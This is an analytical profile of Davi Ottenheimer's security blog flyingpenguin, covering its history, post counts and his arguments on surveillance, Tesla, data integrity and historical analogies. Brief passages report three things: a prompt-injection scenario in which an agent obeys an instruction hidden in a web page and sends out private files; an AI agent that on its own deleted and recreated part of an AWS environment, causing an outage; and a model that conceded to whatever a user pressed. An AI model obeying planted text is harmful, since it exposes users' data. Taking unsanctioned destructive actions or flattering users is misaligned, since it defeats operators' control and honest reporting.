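# The flyingpenguin blog: Davi Ottenheimer's commentary on technology risk

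## The blog, its author and its archive

Davi Ottenheimer is the sole author of flyingpenguin, a blog about information security, history and politics that shares its name and website with his security consultancy. On the *About* page he offers it free, "with no ads or trackers". That promise covers only other people's advertising, since the site's menu links to the consultancy's services and a box beside the posts promotes his book on big data. In a typical post, he quotes a passage from the news and argues with it. Some posts are two sentences long, and others are well over a thousand words.

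Ottenheimer came to security from history and philosophy. He studied political science and philosophy at Macalester College, where he wrote an honours thesis on the ethics of military intervention. He then took a master's in international history at the London School of Economics (LSE), with a thesis on disinformation and asymmetric warfare (conflict between sides of very unequal strength). RSA Conference's speaker profile, *Davi Ottenheimer*, confirms the LSE degree, but the thesis subjects come from his own account. Those subjects explain a good deal about the blog, where he writes about wars as readily as about software and will call a vendor's report "disinformation" when most people in his trade would call it marketing.

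At Yahoo, Ottenheimer was the "dedicated paranoid", responsible by his own count for the safety of more than two billion users. (That figure probably counts accounts, since only a little over a billion people were online in 2006, the one year he gives for his work there.) From 2017 he built up a team at the database company MongoDB that developed client-side field-level encryption, which scrambles chosen parts of a record before they leave the customer's machine, so that whoever runs the database cannot read them. He then went to Inrupt, the company behind Solid, a project of World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee to give people control of the data that websites now hold about them. *CHANGEMAKERS*, an interview that he reposted, introduces him as someone who has spent 25 years applying security models to protect human rights.

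Which of these posts he still holds is harder to establish than it should be, because most of the profiles have no date. VoiceAmerica's *Davi Ottenheimer*, which looks forward to a book due in spring 2020, has him as Inrupt's security architect. RSA Conference, whose latest listed talk by him is from May 2021, has him as its vice president of trust and digital ethics, and so does IANS's *Davi Ottenheimer*, a profile from a security research firm. His own About page must date from 2024 or later, since it mentions a speech he gave at an LSE graduation that year. There he is president of flyingpenguin and "helps lead security" on Solid, with no mention of Inrupt or a title. So the consultancy and some role in Solid are probably current, Yahoo and MongoDB are past, and the vice presidency is uncertain. (The same page still describes the big data book as his next one.)

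Ottenheimer draws on his practical experience in his writing. In a 2026 post he criticized a report by Wiz, a cloud security company, on post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Wiz had called one part of the changeover, the step in which two computers agree on a key, a "solved problem" that just needed software updates. Ottenheimer answered that he had once managed fifteen teams for a year just to switch off one outdated version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, at a small company. He also explained that the new method sends 1,216 bytes of key material where the old one sent 32, so the opening message of a connection may no longer fit in a single network packet, and older equipment that expects one packet may drop the connection. He cited Wiz's own figure that fewer than 15% of installations of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption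 library, could use the new methods at all. He is right that the migration is unfinished, but Wiz published the figures itself and its sentence was about whether the method exists and works, so the disagreement is partly about what "solved" means.

His past can also be a reason to read him with care. In a post that appears on the same page as flyingpenguin's *Charity Spend Doesn’t Compensate for Billionaire Misconduct*, he compared Yahoo's troubles in 2007 with Facebook's in 2021 and judged Facebook less moral. Yahoo had helped the Chinese government identify a dissident, whom the government later imprisoned. Ottenheimer doesn't mention in the post that he used to work at Yahoo, though readers can find this on the About page.

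### The date of 1995

Ottenheimer's motto for the site is "a blog about the poetry of information security, since 1995", and on the About page he claims to have updated it continuously since December 22, 1995.

The name flyingpenguin dates from 1996 at the earliest. According to the site, Ottenheimer spent 1995 at the University of Iowa building control systems for a robotic telescope, which ran on the free operating system Linux. At the start of 1996, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, announced that its mascot would be a penguin. Ottenheimer read about penguins, learned that they swim by flapping their wings, which scientists count as flying, and named his site after them. The site itself could still be as old as claimed, because he also recalls keeping many websites in those years "under various names", and one of them could have become flyingpenguin.

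Ottenheimer (2001), in *Update*, wrote "hello world" on December 18, 2001, and explained that the site now updated dynamically after years of coding by hand. Two days later, under the heading "Relaunch!", Ottenheimer (2001) described the site as "always my personal space written by me" and said he was now trusting someone else's software. Short notes about photographs and a links page followed on December 21 and 22. He had therefore kept an older, handmade site for years, but he did not specify how many.

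Is there anything older? Exactly two posts, it seems, and the page numbers give them away. The site displays four posts to a page, newest first. Around April 18, 2026, Ottenheimer's archive had 1,701 pages, and the four posts of December 2001 filled page 1,700, which left somewhere between one and four older posts for the last page. He published three more posts over the next two days or so. The archive then had 1,702 pages, with a single post on the last one. Three new posts can only produce that result if the old last page held two. (This assumes that he deleted nothing and added no backdated posts in between.)

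One of the two is "Computer Haiku", which comes directly before "hello world" in the site's navigation and must date from between the summer of 1995 and December 2001. The other is *Water Song* (Ottenheimer, 1995), an eight-line poem about sailing during the spring thaw, dated August 2, 1995. If that date is correct, the poem is more than four months older than the blog.

But the site runs on WordPress, publishing software that lets an author put any date on a post. WordPress first appeared in 2003, so Ottenheimer must have entered or imported the poem long after 1995, though he may well have written it that summer. The 2001 posts also predate WordPress, but their content fits their dates, since they show a man trying out new software and fixing his links. December 22, the claimed birthday, is also the date of the last relaunch note, six years later. This could be chance or an anniversary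 he had in mind, or he may have worked out the 1995 date afterwards from the 2001 one.

There is therefore good evidence for a dated blog going back nearly twenty-five years, to December 2001, and for a hand-coded predecessor of unknown age. A personal site in 1995 is plausible, since Ottenheimer was already putting telescopes on the internet. But the archive does not support continuous updating since 1995, because it contains only one post, the haiku, between August 1995 and December 2001.

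### Some seven thousand posts

The same page numbers show that Ottenheimer had published 6,805 posts by about April 20, 2026, enough to fill 1,701 pages of four posts each, with one post left over.

The blog's archive and its lists of recent posts give two estimates of how often Ottenheimer now posts. On September 9, 2026, posts from about January 2 were on page 170 of his archive. At four posts a page, the 169 newer pages held 676 posts from 250 days, or about 2.7 a day. He seems to have slowed down in the autumn. The lists of recent posts show eighteen titles for roughly November 11 to 21, or 1.6 a day, and he seems to have published two of those stories in both German and English. Adding posts to the April count at these two rates gives a total of between 7,100 and 7,400 by late November 2026.

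These are all estimates, but the difference from earlier years is too large for small errors to matter. From December 2001 to April 2026 he averaged about 0.77 posts a day (6,803 posts in 8,889 days). In 2026 he has been writing at two to three and a half times that pace, and the posts from the first eight months of the year make up nearly a tenth of the whole archive. A sample of recent posts will therefore give a distorted picture of the blog. For example, all four posts on the page from the first days of January attack Elon Musk or his car company Tesla, one of them at length and another in little more than a line above a quoted news report.

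### Six categories and a motto

The menu sorts posts under security, history, poetry, energy, food and sailing. The last five are partly hobbies, but Ottenheimer, a security consultant, tends to treat them as security subjects too.

In 2007, Ottenheimer wrote a post about biodiesel, prompted by Oregon laws that required fuel sellers to blend in ethanol and biodiesel. The standard objection is that fuel crops take land from food. Ottenheimer replied that biodiesel can be made from waste oil and that American farms already grow a subsidised surplus. He then turned to organic food and criticised John Krebs, then head of Britain's Food Standards Agency, who had said there was no evidence that organic produce was more nutritious. Ottenheimer argued that a lack of evidence is a reason to do research and doesn't justify telling the public there is no benefit. He concluded that fuel made at home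 from waste and well-grown crops "makes a lot of security sense". His point about missing evidence is sound, but his own evidence was weaker than he claimed. He cited studies that found more antioxidants in organic tomatoes and more vitamins in organic milk, but higher nutrient levels don't prove that the food makes people healthier, as a nutritionist quoted in the same post had more or less pointed out.

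Ottenheimer also writes about risk in sailing. In a post that ran alongside flyingpenguin's *Having fun with wifi neighbors*, he quoted an account of a crew whose boat hit a whale and sank 500 miles from shore. The account described the crew as very lucky, but Ottenheimer thought hitting a whale was bad luck and that they survived because they had planned properly and carried the right emergency gear. He also wondered why nobody sold a decent kit for patching a hull at sea, given all the progress in boats and rescue equipment.

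Perhaps one in eight posts on flyingpenguin is filed under poetry. The category reaches at least page 210, which at four posts a page means at least 837 posts. Ottenheimer uses the category loosely, though. It includes "hello world", "Relaunch!" and the playwright Harold Pinter's Nobel lecture, which is mostly about American foreign policy. The blog's mix of topics has probably shifted, since judging by their titles, none of the eighteen posts from November 2026 is about sailing or food.

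On the About page, Ottenheimer explains the phrase "the poetry of information security" with an analogy: "efficient and effective security is to information technology what poetry is to language". He explains it in terms of trust, comparing access to reliable technology with access to reliable ideas. The analogy is fairly loose, and it is hard to see what would count against it. His other reason for invoking poetry is more concrete and reveals more about how he works. He thinks that history teaching dwells on who fought and who won, and so hides the everyday decisions of the people who lived through the battles. Poems preserve some of those decisions. His example is the soldiers of the American Civil War, who held poetry competitions in the lines while they waited for the next day's fighting. He therefore treats poems as historical sources, which is why the blog's poetry and history categories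 overlap so often.

### Integrity, vulnerability and exploit

One early poetry post, about Emily Dickinson, happens to illustrate the security term that Ottenheimer cares about most. Her first editors changed her spelling, punctuation and wording in 1890 to suit the taste of the day. He complained that almost a century passed before readers could easily get the poems as she wrote them.

Security people usually divide what they protect into three properties. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, and a lost laptop full of customer records, the subject of one of Ottenheimer's posts from 2006, is a failure of it. Availability means that people can get at the thing when they need it. Integrity means that data and systems are correct and that nobody has wrongly altered them. Dickinson's readers in 1890 had the book in their hands, and no secret had leaked, but the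 text was not hers. (He does not use the word "integrity" in that post. The complaint is the same one, though.)

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the working code or method that uses the flaw to take control or cause damage. In a 2006 post on using phones as car keys, Ottenheimer complained about Bluetooth devices with a factory-set PIN of 0000. The fixed PIN is a vulnerability, and a program that finds such a device, sends 0000 and takes it over is an exploit. Many flaws are in code that an attacker cannot reach, or do nothing worse than crash a program, so the number of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many break-ins are possible. Much of Ottenheimer's 2026 series on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos depends on this distinction.

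He uses "integrity" much more broadly than textbooks do. In 2026 he tested another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, with questions about history and described its wrong answers as "integrity breaches". The term is defensible because the definition of integrity includes correctness, though a security engineer might object that nobody had tampered with anything. He uses the same alarming phrase for ordinary error and deliberate corruption, so a reader has to check each time which he means. The test was informal. He asked questions and pushed back hard on the answers, and the model conceded. He noticed that it adopted whatever position he pressed on it, and counted this as a further fault. It is a fault, but it also makes the model's concessions, which he quotes at length, poor evidence that its first answers were wrong.

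## Security, surveillance and automation over twenty years

In August 2026 Ottenheimer wrote about SignalTrace, a police surveillance product, with a headline that included "I called it in 2010". His old posts are still online, so readers can check that claim. They can do the same for self-driving cars, which he was criticising in 2016, and to a lesser degree for his view that wrong data is the main danger in AI.

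### From car keys to SignalTrace

SignalTrace is an add-on for automatic licence plate readers, the roadside cameras that log passing cars. According to 404 Media's *This Company Will Add Phone, AirPod, and Smartwatch Trackers*, it would also collect the identifiers of phones, watches and other Bluetooth devices inside those cars, so that police could follow particular people. The maker, Leonardo, gives an example in InsideEVs' *License Plate Cameras Are About To Start Tracking A Lot More*. Seventy cars in a hundred may contain an iPhone, but only one will contain a certain model of iPhone together with an Audi radio, Bose headphones, a Garmin watch and a key finder. Devices that keep turning up together form an "electronic fingerprint", which the system can link to a plate. Leonardo says it does not capture the contents of anyone's device, The Drive reported.

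Ottenheimer replied, on the same page as flyingpenguin's *Ears Off at Sea*, that the press had mistaken an old capability for a new one. He is right about the product, which had a patent in 2024 under the name EOC Plus. Police Magazine's *Leonardo U.S. Cyber & Security Solutions Introduces SignalTrace* (2026) carries the company's announcement of the new name. Ottenheimer also argues, more broadly, that cars became trackable through a series of separate decisions, none of which anyone presented as surveillance.

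| Years | Who decided, and why | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2007 | Congress and regulators, for safety, after deaths in Fords with Firestone tyres | A pressure sensor in each wheel that broadcasts its own identifier |
| 2002–2003 | The Pentagon and Walmart, for logistics; Michelin, for tyre records | Radio tags on goods, and a chip in the tyre that links it to the vehicle |
| 2006 | Insurers, against theft, by accrediting a system called Auto-txt | The owner's phone, tied to the car by Bluetooth |
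| 2010 | Transport departments, to time traffic, with BlueTOAD sensors | Roadside receivers for Bluetooth signals already in the car |

The safety decision is the best example of how this can happen unintentionally. The first federal rule, in 2002, would have let carmakers detect a soft tyre from wheel speed, without a radio. A court struck down that rule in 2003 because it fell short of the safety standard Congress had set, and the replacement in effect required a sensor inside each tyre. Clemson Vehicular Electronics Laboratory's *Improved Tire Pressure Monitoring* confirms that monitoring has been compulsory in new American cars since September 2007 and that most systems use radio.

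SignalTrace probably can't read those sensors, though. Ryan O'Horo, a consultant who found several apparent installations in Maryland, told reporters that its flat antenna probably can't receive the frequencies most of the sensors use, according to Carscoops. The sensors also transmit only every 30 to 120 seconds while the car is moving, The Autopian reported. At 60 miles an hour, that is once every half mile to two miles for each wheel, so even a better antenna would miss many of them. Leonardo's brochure lists tyre sensors among the devices it tracks, and Ottenheimer accepted that claim. This doesn't undermine his history of how the signals got into the car, but his safety example may have little to do with the product he was writing about.

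In 2010, flyingpenguin's *BlueTOAD (Bluetooth Travel Time Origin and Destination)* described sensors that read the unique address of a passing Bluetooth device to estimate traffic speeds. Ottenheimer wrote that the data "can be tapped by law enforcement", the line he quotes in 2026. He was right, and early, but his quotation omits the rest of the sentence, where he softened the claim with "or at least requested by a court". He also thought Bluetooth "potentially less sensitive than license plates", since nothing permanently ties a device's address to a person. He explained that he kept his own Bluetooth off mainly to save the battery, not because he was "very worried about being tracked". He did not suggest that someone would pair the devices with license plates, which is the purpose of SignalTrace.

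In 2026 he also says that he demonstrated the "exact capability" Leonardo now sells. His 2010 test used Google's traffic data to follow one person's phone, with no roadside sensor and no group of devices, so "exact" is too strong. (That same post contains a better prediction, which he mentions only in passing: that devices could change their addresses to make tracking harder. Phones began doing so in 2014.)

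The 2006 post on Auto-txt supports him less. He now says that he "flagged the design at the time", and he did, but he criticized it only as a lock. He argued that a thief might replay or jam the phone's signal, and that requiring a phone as well as a key proves nothing more about the owner, since both are just things to carry. He quoted a passage that described Auto-txt as a tracking system and did not object to that. He did ask a good question, which was whether the insurers' accreditation was meant to help recover cars or to sell them.

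His best point about SignalTrace, which neither of those old posts makes, is that once phones started rotating their addresses, trackers had a reason to look at the group of devices instead, because headphones, car radios and key finders mostly keep the same address for life. That explains why Leonardo sells fingerprints made of many devices. Ottenheimer says he was already describing the problem of a "graph of Bluetooth devices" in a San Francisco radio interview around 2013.

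In 2013 a county in Washington state planned to spend $540,000 on Bluetooth traffic monitoring, and officials said they would remove part of each address so that police could not use it to find a particular device, according to TheTerseOne, in *Connecting To Unsecured Bluetooth Car Systems To Monitor Traffic Flow*. It is unclear how widely police will adopt SignalTrace, which a researcher writing in The Conversation described as tested and marketed but "not yet an established police practice". Commenting on the first news reports in *Enhanced License Plate Tracking* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier thought it was bad but minor compared with what smartphones already collect. Ottenheimer had made a similar judgment in 2010, when he was more concerned about Google than about BlueTOAD.

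### Tesla, Waymo and the 2016 keynote

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and holds a speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Three months later, Ottenheimer gave a keynote about the crash at BSides Las Vegas, a hacker conference, and advertised it by writing that "we could have saved a Tesla owner's life" (Ottenheimer (2016), abstract, *2016 BSidesLV Ground Truth Keynote*).

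The slides for *Great Disasters of Machine Learning* (Ottenheimer, 2016) listed what Autopilot was known to do, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, beside the chief executive's description of it as "Steering to Avoid Collision". Ottenheimer argued that aggressive marketing and secrecy about software still in testing had left "zero safety margin even for experts". His example of an expert was Brown, who had posted nearly two dozen videos of Autopilot and seemed to know its limits, yet admitted in one of them that he hadn't been watching when a truck drifted into his lane. Wagenseil (2016), the journalist who covered the talk, reported that Ottenheimer held Brown "just as culpable" as Tesla, because Brown had trusted the car to drive better than he could.

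Ottenheimer also calculated that Brown had eleven seconds to see the trailer. He divided 1,000 feet by 95 feet a second, which is the speed limit of 65 miles an hour. His own slide lists the car's speed as 74 miles an hour, which would have given Brown about nine seconds, still plenty for a driver who was looking.

Investigators later divided the blame in much the same way. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2017 that the truck driver had failed to yield, that Brown had relied too heavily on the automation, and that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had closed its inquiry earlier that year without finding a defect.

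A jury has since gone further, deciding in August 2025 that the way Tesla had designed and released Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, as Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* summarised it. The case arose from a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee bent down for his phone while his Model S was on Autopilot, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 miles an hour, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver. Jurors gave Tesla 33% of the responsibility, Carscoops (2026) reported, so they blamed the company less than Ottenheimer had in Brown's case. The judge refused to overturn the award in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal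 Autopilot Crash* (2026).

In July 2026 three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to cancel the award against Tesla or cut its $200 million punitive part, arguing that excessive damages discourage useful innovation (ifeng, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). The verdict shows that a jury can accept Ottenheimer's argument, but Tesla has often won or settled such cases, so it doesn't show that juries generally will.

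Tesla's marketing, which he has criticized, is also being challenged in court. Buyers have brought a class action over the company's promises about "Full Self-Driving", its more advanced system, which still needs a supervising driver despite its name. Tesla argues on appeal that nobody has shown every buyer saw the statement in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

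A current federal investigation also involves conditions uncomfortably similar to those in Brown's crash. Tesla said in 2016 that Autopilot had not noticed a white trailer "against a brightly lit sky". In March 2026 NHTSA escalated a probe into whether Full Self-Driving copes with glare, fog and similar conditions. It had by then counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its published summary. The probe covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this stage as the one that typically comes before a recall, though NHTSA has not yet found a defect. Still, Ottenheimer's 2016 warning has held up well on driver assistance.

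He did worse on driverless cars. In the same talk he called Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, another case of overconfidence, and said such cars could barely manage a freeway, the easiest kind of road, and would not be able to deal with city traffic. His evidence was reasonable at the time, since about 90% of the times Google's test cars had handed back control were on streets. But Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that the company was still running on city streets as of November 18 and giving more than half a million rides a week there. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo had just stopped using freeways, after several cars drove into a construction closure and California barred them. So his order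 of difficulty was backwards, at least that month. He might answer that he gave no date and had said the machines would take a long time to catch up, which could arguably mean ten years.

Ottenheimer still writes about Tesla crashes constantly, but less carefully than he wrote about Brown's. After a Tesla killed two people in California in 2026, a witness said it had been going 80 or 90 miles an hour and making a scraping noise. Ottenheimer concluded from the noise that the suspension had probably failed, though speed alone could explain the crash.

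### Wrong data as a security problem

The crash of Brown's car was a failure of integrity, because its computers were running and had leaked no secrets but were wrong about what was in front of it. Ottenheimer was collecting such failures in 2016. A Cambridge program labelled more than 90% of the pixels in street scenes correctly, and he replied to its makers with a badly labelled example and the remark "We're not in United Kingdom anymore". That November he also discussed deliberate interference in a talk to a New Zealand hacker conference (Ottenheimer (2016), in *Pwning Machine Learning (ML) for Fun and Profit*; to "pwn" a system is to take control of it).

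Ottenheimer set out the general argument with Schneier in a 2025 article for Communications of the ACM, "Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity". They argued that the early web mostly needed availability, that confidentiality became pressing once people put their private lives online, and that integrity matters most now that AI systems act on data by themselves. They defined integrity broadly, as Ottenheimer does on the blog. There is a good case for their ranking, because corrupted input can lead to a loss of confidentiality. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent that obeys it can send out private files. Both men have worked for Inrupt, however, and in another essay that year they recommended its project, Solid.

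The broad definition can also cover almost anything. In March 2026 Ottenheimer wrote about Meta's camera glasses, after Swedish journalists found that workers in Nairobi were labelling footage of people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. He said this was becoming "the largest integrity breach in history". Almost anyone else in security would call it a breach of confidentiality. He does have a reason for the term, because shop staff had told customers that the data stayed on the device, which gave buyers a false belief about the product. But by that reasoning any salesman's lie is an integrity breach, and the term no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

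An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, fits the idea better. According to Ottenheimer's February 2026 account, an AI agent decided on its own to delete and recreate part of its environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers would notice the lost availability, but the cause was a wrong change to a working system. Amazon blamed "user error" and called AI's involvement a coincidence. Ottenheimer complained that the company would not blame AI for outages while telling staff that AI was replacing them in its 30,000 job cuts.

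It's a good jibe, but it doesn't settle what went wrong. "User error" could be accurate if an engineer gave the agent more access than it needed. The phrase also holds a person responsible, as Ottenheimer usually demands, whereas he writes in his own headline about outages that Amazon's AI is "causing". His objection would be stronger if he asked which person was responsible. Someone typed the command or set the permissions, but a more senior person presumably decided to let agents work on live systems.

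### Who should answer for it

Across security, surveillance and automation, Ottenheimer asks who is responsible when something goes wrong. In his 2016 slides, he told the audience to hold the "Algowner", the owner of the algorithm, accountable, and mocked Uber for raising fares during a hostage crisis as though there were "no person in charge here". Ottenheimer (2021) asked how often a product may fail a basic rule before people accept that it might never become safe. In August 2026 he applied the idea of owner accountability to Mark Zuckerberg's yacht, whose crew had not answered a radio request to help a small boat that was out of fuel. The yacht's spokesperson said the crew had been on a different channel and the owner was not aboard. Ottenheimer replied that the choice of channel is a policy made ashore by people who answer to the owner, and "was not made by sea fairies". He had no evidence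 of what the yacht's standing orders were, and he conceded that nobody had broken the law.

The principle works well for Autopilot, where a known company chose the name, the design and the advertising, but badly for the tyre sensors. Congress wanted fewer deaths and a court enforced what Congress had written, and it is hard to say which of them is to blame for the tracking signal. By his own account, Ottenheimer also played a part. He cites as a credential his work around 2002 on the military supply tags that he counts among SignalTrace's predecessors. Tagging pallets is very different from following people, but most of the other people in his table could offer a similar defence.

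Ottenheimer has a more direct stake in AI agents because he has built Wirken, a tool for governing them. If the AWS outage shows that companies need a separate layer of control over what an agent may do, it supports the case for products like his. But if an engineer simply set the permissions wrongly, Amazon's existing access controls would have been enough, and "user error" is a fair description.

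## How the blog uses military, colonial and economic history

Ottenheimer usually judges a news story by comparing it with an episode from the past. He recounts the episode in some detail, points to a feature it shares with the story, and then gives a verdict on the people in the news. Much of the persuasion comes from the past episode, because its outcome is known.

Such an argument is a historical analogy, in which the writer expects the present case to behave like a past one because the two share a relevant feature. It works only if that feature helped cause the past outcome and the cases don't differ in any important way. Two companies may both have started in a garage, but that is no reason to invest in the second unless the garage helped make the first one rich. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials to use history, recommended in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that people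 write down the differences as well as the likenesses before relying on a comparison, and separate what they know about the present from what they presume. Ottenheimer is very good at finding likenesses but seldom lists the differences.

### Hackers, a virus and the speed of policy

Ottenheimer makes his most ambitious comparison in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, published on April 13, 2026. Six days earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because of its reported hacking ability. He called the announcement FUD ("fear, uncertainty and doubt"), meaning alarm spread to sell a product or a policy. In FUD, as he describes it, someone who stands to gain presents a real technical capability as a threat to civilisation, using the language of national security to make doubters look naive. He says the panic passes but leaves a law or a market behind.

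Ottenheimer's first precedent is the 414s, young Milwaukee hackers who dialled into computers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a few hospitals in 1983. That June, President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a boy who hacks into an air defence computer, and asked his top general whether it could happen. In September 1984, Reagan signed directive NSDD-145, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, a role in protecting sensitive civilian government computers. Ottenheimer wrote that the 414s "produced NSDD-145 in fifteen months."

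According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the fifteen months actually run from Reagan's question, and the 414s became national news only that August. The film also had a better factual basis than most scares. Its writers had checked the plot with Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned in 1967 about the dangers of networked computers and had helped design the air defence command's software.

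Officials had other reasons to write the directive. By late August 1983 a working group was already revising a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications, according to a CIA cover note attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The signed version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is mostly concerned with foreign intelligence services. The film probably sped up the revision, and it may be why the directive covered computers at all. But the cover note also shows that the NSA had prepared the draft that expanded its own role, a fact that would have helped Ottenheimer.

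Ottenheimer is wrong that this expansion "remains in force today". Civil liberties advocates in Congress objected to it, Kaplan writes, and the first President Bush rescinded most of NSDD-145 in the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990). The replacement gave officials authority only over national security systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Ottenheimer traces to the same panic, is still in force.

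Ottenheimer then claimed that policy had moved "a factor of seventy-five" faster for Mythos. He got this figure by dividing fifteen months, or about 450 days, by the six days in which, he wrote, Mythos had "produced a Treasury emergency meeting". This compares the time taken to sign a directive with the time taken to hold a meeting. He also had the wrong date, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on April 7, the day of the announcement, as reported in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. With the correct date, the interval is zero days, so his ratio can't be calculated. Reagan also held a meeting quickly in 1983, when he brought up the film with cabinet members and congressional leaders four days after he saw it.

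A fairer comparison became possible on June 2, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| | 1983–84 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Reagan sees *WarGames*, June 4, 1983 | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 7, 2026 |
| First high-level meeting | 4 days later | The same day |
| Signed presidential document | 471 days later | 56 days later |

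That makes policy about eight times faster, which is still a striking change. Mondaq names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a catalyst alongside Mythos. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House planned to sign an earlier version in May but dropped it after last-minute phone calls.

The order's contents are better evidence for Ottenheimer's argument than his arithmetic is, because they again give an intelligence agency a say over civilian technology after an alarm about hacking. Trump ruled out compulsory licensing, but he put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer these models for government access before release.

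Ottenheimer's second precedent is the 1992 scare over the Michelangelo virus, which destroyed data on infected computers every year on March 6, the artist's birthday. He writes that John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, predicted five million infections, that antivirus sales tripled, and that the virus hit only a few thousand machines. According to Stanford University (2000), McAfee predicted a range of 50,000 to 5 million. The virus history *1992 Michelangelo* puts the damage at 5,000 to 10,000 machines. Smarter MSP reports that one software seller made 16% of its two-year antivirus sales in February 1992. That is nearly four times the seller's monthly average, which is consistent with sales tripling but can't confirm that they did across the industry.

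A seller's alarm does seem to have driven the sales, so this precedent passes the main part of the test. Marketing also started early. A March 1992 timeline in *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) lists two events for January 28: reports that a manufacturer had shipped up to 500 infected computers, and another company's announcement that it would bundle antivirus software.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because Michelangelo had a trigger date. By March 7 anyone could see that the highest forecasts had failed, but no single day can settle how dangerous an AI model is. The low count doesn't prove that the warning was useless, because many owners had checked their machines beforehand. Businesses had "woken up to the threat" and installed defences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer Virus Update* (1995).

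Ottenheimer argues that the Michelangelo virus scare did lasting harm by pushing the industry towards blocklists, which stop known viruses, and away from allowlists, which let only approved programs run. But according to Smarter MSP, antivirus programs released after October 1991 could already deal with Michelangelo. The industry was therefore relying on lists of known viruses before the panic began.

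### Jevons, DeepSeek and the plantation

On January 27, 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, an AI model said to match OpenAI's o1, and had reportedly developed an earlier model for $5.6 million, compared with $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that investors feared cheap AI would make expensive data centres pointless, and that Nvidia's shares fell 13% before the market opened. Nadella replied that people would use far more AI once it got cheaper.

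In the 1860s, the English economist William Stanley Jevons worried about how long Britain's coal would last. Optimists thought that better steam engines would save coal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox*, from the economics column Digitopoly, sets out his reply. A more efficient engine makes each turn of a wheel cheaper, so factories find more uses for turning wheels, which reduces the saving. Suppose an engine needs half as much coal per turn. If factories then want 50% more turns, coal use falls by a quarter, but if they want three times as many, it rises by half. Jevons thought either outcome was possible. For AI, the scarce input is chips, and Nadella argued that investors shouldn't assume demand for them would fall.

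In *Microsoft CEO Misread of Jevons Paradox Exposes the DeepSeek Challenge*, Ottenheimer replied that Jevons had been "documenting how efficiency improvements democratize access to technology", and that cheaper technology usually brings down dominant companies. This is a worse misreading than Nadella's. Jevons was asking how much coal Britain would burn, and his argument doesn't depend on who owns the engines. Still, Ottenheimer correctly saw that demand for AI can grow without demand for Microsoft's AI growing, and Nadella had an obvious interest in treating the two as the same.

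Ottenheimer tried to fill that gap with the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network, and cast DeepSeek as its inventor, Thomas Carter. AT&T insisted that only its own equipment was safe to use. But Carter needed more than a cheaper product to beat AT&T. He won in 1968 because the Federal Communications Commission ruled against the company's ban, and it took a government antitrust case to break the company up years later. Microsoft was also free to sell its rival's model, R1, and began offering it on its Azure cloud service that same week.

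The barbed wire example supports Nadella's argument. Ottenheimer describes rural communities using wire for fences and cheap local telephone networks, beyond the control of "distant corporate masters". But the history he quotes is about Washburn, a telegraph wire manufacturer that acquired barbed wire patents and greatly expanded its business. An established company prospered from a new use for wire, as Nadella hoped Microsoft would from new technology.

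Ottenheimer's colonial argument is that Azure is an "AI plantation" and that American dominance of AI is neo-colonialism, which usually means controlling another country's economy without governing it. Everyone else does depend on the few companies that own the machines and set the prices, but plantations ran on forced labour and seized land, while Azure's customers can leave, even if leaving is expensive. American chip restrictions would have been a better parallel, because a powerful country deciding which technology another may buy is much closer to colonial trade policy. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, as Rogelberg notes. Ottenheimer mentions DeepSeek's "inferior" chips but not the restrictions.

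Economists have mostly used the paradox to think about resources. Digitopoly predicts that efficiency will increase demand for chips that run finished models, and the economic historian Albert Schram, whom Rogelberg quotes, worried that more efficient AI would use up more storage and natural resources. Neither uses the paradox to predict which companies will win.

### The Californian and the yacht

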